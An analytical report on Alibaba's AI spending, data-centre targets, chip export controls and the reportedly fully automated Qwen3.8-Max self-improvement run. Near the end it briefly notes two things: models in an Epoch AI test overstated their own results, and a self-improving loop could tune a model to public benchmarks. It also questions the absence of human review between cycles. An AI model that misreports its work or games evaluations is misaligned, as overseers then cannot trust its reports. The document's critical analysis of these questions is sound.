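Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports capital expenditure of RMB 50.5 billion in the next quarter. This figure covers the whole group, but Alibaba said most of it went on cloud infrastructure. If all of it counts towards the plan, total spending reached about RMB 240 billion after 19 months. At that quarter's rate, Alibaba would spend the remaining RMB 140 billion by about June 2027, eight months before the three years are up.

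So Alibaba was on course to keep Wu's promise, but it does not seem to have replaced the RMB 380 billion with a higher official total. In November 2026, Rao Fuying (饶富英, 2026) still gave that figure as the company's plan in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

Growth in the cloud business has kept pace with the spending so far:

| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure (RMB billion) | Free cash outflow (RMB billion) | Cloud revenue growth, year on year |
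|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 26% |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 21.8 | 34% |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 44.7 | 45% |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 34.5 | 53% |

The growth rates for the two years are not strictly comparable, because in 2026 Alibaba began to report its cloud business together with T-Head, its chip-design company. Some of the extra spending also went on higher component prices rather than more computing power. Consumer subsidies, as well as AI, used up cash in 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba's AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Hits Profit* (2025), on the first results after the speech, attributed the fall in profit to both the subsidies and data centres.

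Demand has supported Ling's view, but the doubts about earnings remain justified. Phoenix Finance's *阿里三季度财报* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 quarter the cloud and chip business made RMB 8.8 billion on Alibaba's own measure of operating profit, up 121%. The division that develops Qwen models and apps lost RMB 10.5 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. Together they lost about RMB 1.7 billion, compared with a profit of about RMB 0.6 billion a year earlier. The group's net profit tripled to RMB 64.4 billion, but this is a poor measure of how its AI business performed, because gains on investments and interest came to RMB 73.3 billion.

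Wu has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years. Alibaba spent more than RMB 118 billion in the two quarters to September 2026 and, by his estimate, should recover it by 2029.

### The 20-gigawatt target

At the September 2026 conference, Alibaba set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Capacity here means how much power the data centres can draw at once.

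Goldman Sachs put Alibaba's capacity at about 5 to 6 gigawatts and said the target implied adding 1 to 2 gigawatts a year over the next several years. That pace is too slow to meet the target, which requires adding 14 to 15 gigawatts in a little over six years, or about 2.3 a year. If Alibaba added only 1 to 2 a year until the end of 2029, it would then need to add between 2.7 and 4 a year to finish on time. Goldman's estimate fits the target only if Alibaba does most of the building in the later years, and those plans are the easiest to change.

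The banks' spending forecasts were nevertheless far above the original plan. Goldman expected capital expenditure of RMB 209 billion, 243 billion and 260 billion in the financial years 2027 to 2029, a total of 712 billion. Citi forecast 258 billion, 283 billion and 282 billion for the same years, a total of 823 billion. It had raised these forecasts by 13%, 41% and 57% after the new target persuaded its analysts that spending would stay high. These increases imply that before the conference Citi had expected spending to fall from about 228 billion in 2027 to 180 billion in 2029.

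Alibaba may not pay for all 20 gigawatts itself. Citi assumed that partners would share the investment, and Goldman expected Alibaba to build some data centres itself, develop some with others and rent some. Goldman considered the cost manageable and expected the money to come from e-commerce, cloud profits, existing cash and new financing. Alibaba had already raised about HK$80 billion for AI by selling new shares in August 2026.

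The 20-gigawatt target and the tenfold rise in energy use are both for 2032, but they measure different things, so the first is not an update of the second. Capacity is the most power that data centres can draw at one moment, while energy use is what they consume over a year and depends on how heavily the machines are used. Data centres with 20 gigawatts of capacity would consume about 175 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours) if they ran at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, and about 105 at an average load of 60%.

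The tenfold target is also a ratio, which cannot be converted into an amount without the consumption figure for 2022. If both targets described the same plan, Alibaba Cloud would have used between 10 and 18 terawatt-hours that year. But the two targets may not cover the same buildings, because one may include rented space that the other excludes. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether Alibaba raised its ambitions between the two conferences.

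### The cut that Wu signalled in November 2026

The new target had stood for less than two months when, on 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce published a rule extending its export controls on AI chips. According to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia and Brazil were among the new sites Alibaba had announced on the day of Wu's 2025 speech. ChinaTalk's editor noted at the time that Alibaba's big budget relied largely on using Nvidia chips outside China, because Chinese factories could not make enough of their own.

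Three days after the rule came out, Wu told analysts that Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt target and that capital expenditure might fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* (2026). The assessment was preliminary, and he gave no new number. He still expected Alibaba's investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, with cash flow turning positive in the second half of 2028. Spending could therefore keep rising for some time even if Alibaba cut its plans.

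More of the money will go to Alibaba's own chips. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026) reports that after 2027 Alibaba expects new AI computing power to come mainly from T-Head, and that it will invest heavily in expanding production. T-Head had shipped a total of 560,000 AI chips by April 2026. Its next chip, the Zhenwu V900, goes on sale in the first quarter of 2027, but Wu expected large-scale production to build up only over 2027 and 2028. Until then, Alibaba may be unable to serve some customers. Wu said demand still exceeded supply, yet he cut the goal for cloud revenue growth in the coming year to 30–45%.

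Wu kept another target, $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. Cloud revenue in the September quarter was $9.1 billion, or about $36 billion a year. It would need to grow by about 29% a year for four years to reach $100 billion. The required rate is higher still, because the $36 billion includes sales to Alibaba's own businesses. Growth at the bottom of Wu's new range would probably not be enough, so the target depends on the rebound to 50% or more that he forecast for 2028.

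By 19 November 2026, when they closed in New York at $83.31, the shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year. They had touched their lowest point of 2026 earlier that day. The fall, like the jump in September 2025, is hard to attribute to any one cause, because technology shares were dropping in both markets and sales in Alibaba's core e-commerce business were shrinking. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho raised their target price from $200 to $205 the same day, arguing that the American rule would delay Alibaba's cloud growth but not change the case for investing in the company.

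## Self-improvement at Alibaba after the speech, November 2025 to late 2026

Wu returned to his three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. He renamed the second stage, which he had called autonomous action in September, but kept its motto, assisting humans. In the transcript that Zhang published for TMTPost, Wu calls the stage "the transition toward Artificial General Intelligence" and adds that "we are now at its very beginning".

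Zhang's introduction goes further and attributes to Wu the statement that AGI is "no longer just a concept but a present reality". The transcript does not contain it. TMTPost edited the text for brevity, so Wu may have said something similar in a passage it cut, but the transcript is the better guide to his view and agrees with the September speech, which treated AGI as still to come. An industry at the start of a transition towards AGI has not yet reached it, so the new label changed less than the introduction suggests.

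Wu was firmer about the third stage, saying in Wuzhen that ASI "remains far in the future". In September he had given no hint of when it would arrive. The only date he endorsed was 2035, the Chinese government's target for AI to have transformed the economy and society, a goal that doesn't require superintelligence.

Wu sounded more confident at the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, though he still gave no date for ASI. According to 澎湃新闻, he said that AI had advanced far faster over the past year than expected, and that the technical path to ASI was gradually becoming clear.

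### Machine thinking

Wu built the 2026 keynote around a quantity he called "machine thinking". Alibaba's press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), quotes him as saying that it now totals less than 3% of all human thinking. In the release, he then considers what would happen "if" it reached 1,000 times human capacity. Li's Chinese report omits the "if" and has him predicting that machines will supply more than 1,000 times as much thinking as people.

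If human thinking counts as 1, Wu puts machine thinking at less than 0.03 today and 1,000 in the future he describes. Machine thinking would therefore grow more than 33,000-fold (1,000 / 0.03), and machines would do 99.9% of all thinking (1,000 / 1,001). If today's figure is 0.01, the growth would be 100,000-fold. Wu also expects human thinking to increase, which would make the growth in machine thinking even larger.

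Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) quotes Wu as saying that machines' share of all thinking could grow tens of thousands of times. A share that starts at 3% can grow only about 33-fold before it reaches 100%, so he must have meant the volume of machine thinking.

In the same article, Wu said that machines already do 99.9% of physical work and will eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work. A 99.9% share is a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, so the 1,000 in the forecast probably comes from applying the physical share to cognitive work, not from estimating future demand or computing power.

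Growth of 33,000 times takes about 15 doublings. 版面之外's commentary on the speech, *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts on British steam power, which grew roughly 400 times in 110 years, from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 2.06 million in 1870. Computing grows much faster than steam did, but Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target for 2032 would only increase its data centre capacity about fourfold. Nearly all of the 33,000-fold growth would have to come from more efficient chips and models, other companies, or later years.

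It is also unclear what Wu was counting. According to the commentary, Alibaba has not published a method, and the figure does not convert into tokens and looks more like an assumption about market size. The commentary compares machine thinking to horsepower, which James Watt used to explain steam engines to people who knew what a horse could do. But engineers can measure horsepower as a weight lifted a certain distance in a certain time, and nobody has an equivalent test for thinking.

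Token counts would be a misleading measure of machine thinking. The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the summer of 2026, took 64 steps per task on a test of office work, compared with 14 for its predecessor. The number of tokens it read rose fifteenfold, because the test sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. The new model did better work, but much of the increase came from rereading the same text. Token use can also grow much faster than computing power. According to the commentary, the Chinese insurer Ping An increased its daily token use more than tenfold in under a year, while its computing power did not quite double.

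So the 3% is a guess, and nobody could confirm that machines had reached the 1,000-fold level. The claim that machines will do far more cognitive work than they do now is still plausible. Wu imagined a million agents working on a rare disease that too few human experts study, and that work would be valuable however it was measured.

### How the Qwen3.8-Max run worked

At the same conference, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max had taken part in improving itself. According to Li's report, Wu described recursive self-improvement as the specific path to superintelligence, with a model repeatedly finding its own weaknesses from real feedback, designing experiments, building data and evaluating the results. In 2025 Wu had named raw data from the physical world as one of two conditions for the third stage. "Real feedback" is a looser requirement, because a company can meet it with records of how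 people use its software.

Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads the development of Qwen's language models, described the process, according to 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026). The model first searched internal test logs and user feedback for things it did badly. It set up a pipeline to generate training data for those weaknesses, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. It then tried the data on small models, and data that worked there was used to train the Max model.

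Suppose the logs contained many cases in which the model lost track of totals in long spreadsheets. The model might write a program that produces thousands of spreadsheets with known totals, train a small model on half of them, and test that small model on the other half. If the small model improved, the data would go to the large one. Developers work this way because the trial takes little compute, but a gain in a small model does not always carry over to a large one, and Alibaba did not say how often it did.

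The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective cycles, or about one a day. "Effective" suggests that other cycles failed, but Alibaba did not say how many or how it judged success. Both details matter because test scores vary randomly, so if a system tries a hundred changes and keeps the 33 that scored best, some of those will have scored well by luck.

Most of the 33 cycles were probably experiments on small models, with one or a few updates to Max. According to Alibaba's press release, its cloud platform completed the post-training (the further training that follows the initial training on text) of a leading Qwen model in "just five days". Even at that speed, retraining the full model 33 times in a row would take 165 days.

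It is unclear from the accounts whether an improved version of Qwen3.8-Max took over partway through the 33 cycles. This affects how recursive the process was, since gains build on each other only when a better model takes over the work. If the same version directed every cycle, it automated a month of its engineers' work without getting any better at that work along the way.

Li reports that people had "zero participation" in the run, and the press release calls it fully automated. These descriptions can only apply to what happened inside the loop, since people had chosen the goal, supplied the tools and computing power, and written much of the feedback from which the model started. Still, a month is a long time for unattended research, given that Wu had said in his 2025 speech that agents mostly handled short, standardised jobs.

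### From 40 to 45

Alibaba's main evidence of improvement is a rise from 40 to 45 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The index combines several test results into one score. According to both the press release and Li, the rise came from the self-improvement process together with other post-training.

The other training was substantial. TMTPost's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* reported on 2 September that Alibaba had updated the model after post-training aimed specifically at coding and office work, two of the areas that the index tests. This was probably the version that scored 45, and if so, the post-training could account for most of the gain or little of it. To measure the loop's contribution, Alibaba would have to train another copy of the model in the same way but without the loop's data, and compare the scores. It does not appear to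 have published such a comparison or any technical report on the run.

Even if the loop produced the entire 5-point gain over 33 cycles, the average would be about 0.15 points per cycle. Alibaba gave only the first and last scores, so outsiders can't tell whether later cycles added more or less than earlier ones. That trend would be better evidence about the prospects for superintelligence than the total gain is.

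Alibaba did not name the version of the index either, and the same model has had very different scores on different versions:

| Model | Score | Version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max at launch, August 2026 | 56 or 58 | probably v4.1 or v4.1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max before the update, as Alibaba reported in September | 40 | probably v4.2 or v4.3 |
| Updated Qwen3.8-Max, as Alibaba reported in September | 45 | probably v4.2 or v4.3 |
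| Qwen3.8-Max, build of 2 September, in late 2026 | 34 | probably v5 |

The Decoder gave the launch score as 56, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave 58. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page on a smaller model that Alibaba released that month, shows that v4.1.1 of the index was then in use. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with v4.2, which dropped a science test that had become too easy, added two harder tests of office work, and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. The harder tests could plausibly explain the same model's fall from 56 to 40. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, also mentions a v4.3, so Alibaba could have used either v4.2 or v4.3. The comparison is fair if both of its scores came from the same version, which is likely but unconfirmed.

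Artificial Analysis launched v5 on 27 October and raised the weight of private tests to 60%. Its *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* now gives the September build a score of 34. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, already out when Alibaba updated its model, scored 57 on v5, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Li had placed the improved Qwen3.8-Max in the same top group as the strongest Claude and GPT models, a claim that is hard to defend when the model trails GPT-6 Astra by 23 points.

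Private tests are a useful check on a loop like Alibaba's. A system that looks for weaknesses and produces data to fix them can end up tuning a model to well-known public tests, even if nobody intends it to. The low score on v5 does not show that this happened, since the new version also has harder tasks and gives more weight to long jobs done by agents. Scores for the original and updated models on v5 would show how much of the five-point gain remains on mostly private tests.

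### The chip and the inference software

Two smaller experiments produced results that are easier to interpret. In one, Qwen3.8-Max received the specification of a bus module, a circuit that carries data between parts of a chip. The model designed the circuit, verified it and worked out its physical layout. This took more than 60 hours and over 10,000 calls to electronic design automation tools, the programs engineers use to design and check chips. Liu said the final design took up 42% less area with no loss of performance.

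Alibaba has not said what the design was 42% smaller than. The result would be much more impressive if the comparison was with a circuit that experienced engineers had already refined than if it was with the model's own first draft. According to the press release, the experiment "reduced chip area by 42%", but the reduction applies to one module. If that module occupied 5% of a chip, the whole chip would shrink by about 2%.

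The other experiment concerned inference, the running of a finished model. Qwen3.8-Max adapted SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, so that a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, could run on a new chip from T-Head. Li reports that Qwen3.8-Max had never encountered this chip. Throughput, the amount of text a single running copy can process in a given time, rose by 96%. The starting point is again uncertain, and software not yet tuned for a new chip usually has plenty of room for improvement.

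A computer can check the results of both tasks, as it can with proofs and programs. Design tools measure a circuit's area and check it against its specification, and a clock measures throughput. The results are good evidence that the system can do long engineering jobs in the production of AI, although they too come only from Alibaba. They also matter for self-improvement, because faster inference and smaller circuits make the next round of experiments cheaper.

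### Whether the run meets Wu's conditions

The run most closely matches the engineering half of what Wu called self-learning. Qwen3.8-Max improved the flow of data into training, and its work on the inference software was close to building training infrastructure. There is no sign that it upgraded its own architecture. Qwen3.8-Flash introduced a new architecture that changed the attention mechanism and how information passes between layers, but Alibaba has not credited the model with inventing these changes.

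The other part of self-learning was a model that changes with every interaction. User feedback reached Qwen3.8-Max only through a separate training process and a new release. Between releases its parameters stayed fixed, so it could repeat a mistake after a customer had corrected it.

The run provides almost no evidence on raw physical data. It started from test logs and users' comments, which record how a model performed on digital tasks. The chip experiment took place inside design software, and the accounts don't mention anyone manufacturing the circuit. The inference experiment came closest to using first-hand data because it measured speed on a real chip, but that is only one narrow property of one device. Nothing in the run resembles the vehicle data that Wu had wanted to give a car designer.

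Others at Alibaba still considered such data necessary. *Alibaba Cloud founder* (Liang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the founder of the cloud business wanted the next generation of models to learn from scientific data. At the September conference, Wu said that "a sufficiently clever brain" was not enough and that AI also had to understand sounds, images, expressions and movements. Alibaba previewed a world model, which simulates how a scene changes, and launched a platform for comparing such models, including ones for robots. These projects may eventually help with the first condition, but they had no reported role in the self-improvement run.

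Alibaba's next steps also rely heavily on model size. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max each have 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba plans to expand Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 to between 5 and 10 trillion, two to four times as many, and Wu presented this as progress towards ASI. If those models do better, it will again be hard to tell how much of the gain comes from self-improvement and how much from scale.

### Comparison with the Epoch AI experiment

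AI models still fell short of human researchers in one test of automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent methods.

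These findings do not contradict Alibaba's, because a model can be good at carrying out an established procedure but poor at devising a new one. Qwen3.8-Max repeated an established procedure many times, finding a weakness, generating data for it and testing the data, whereas Epoch AI asked two models for a new procedure. Much of the work in an AI laboratory follows established procedures, but long-term self-improvement probably also requires new ones, because a fixed procedure tends to run out of easy gains. However, Epoch AI's result comes from a single problem, and neither of the models was Qwen.

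Epoch AI also had a human result for comparison. Alibaba did not provide one, so it is unclear whether Qwen's engineers would have gained more or less than five points in a month with the same computing power. The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results when they wrote them up. A model that evaluates its own experiments could make the same error, unless the final measurements come from a source it cannot influence. The Artificial Analysis score is such a measurement for the finished model, but not for the 33 cycles that led to it.

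### What Alibaba has said about safety

Alibaba does not appear to have explained how it keeps a self-improving model safe. In Wuzhen, Wu promised to help build an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future. According to Li, Wu said in 2026 that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values, but this was in a passage about understanding voices, images and gestures. The remark seems more about making AI pleasant to deal with than about controlling it.

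The company has been more specific about agents that work inside businesses. Li Feifei (李飞飞), Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, listed four things that companies need to use agents widely, including support for autonomous operation and continuous evolution, and built-in security, control, trust and identity checks. Alibaba Cloud's new AgentCore platform manages what each agent may access and records what it does. Such controls can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they cannot show whether a model that writes its own training data still behaves as its developers intended.

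ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) noted that the announcements came while American AI leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown. Wu told the conference that Alibaba was "mobilizing every resource" to meet demand.

The published accounts of the Qwen3.8-Max run report only capability results. They do not mention a rule for stopping the process, a person who approved the data before it went into the main model, or tests of whether the model had become more deceptive or easier to misuse. Alibaba may have done some of this without announcing it. But if "zero participation" is accurate, nobody read the training data between one cycle and the next.
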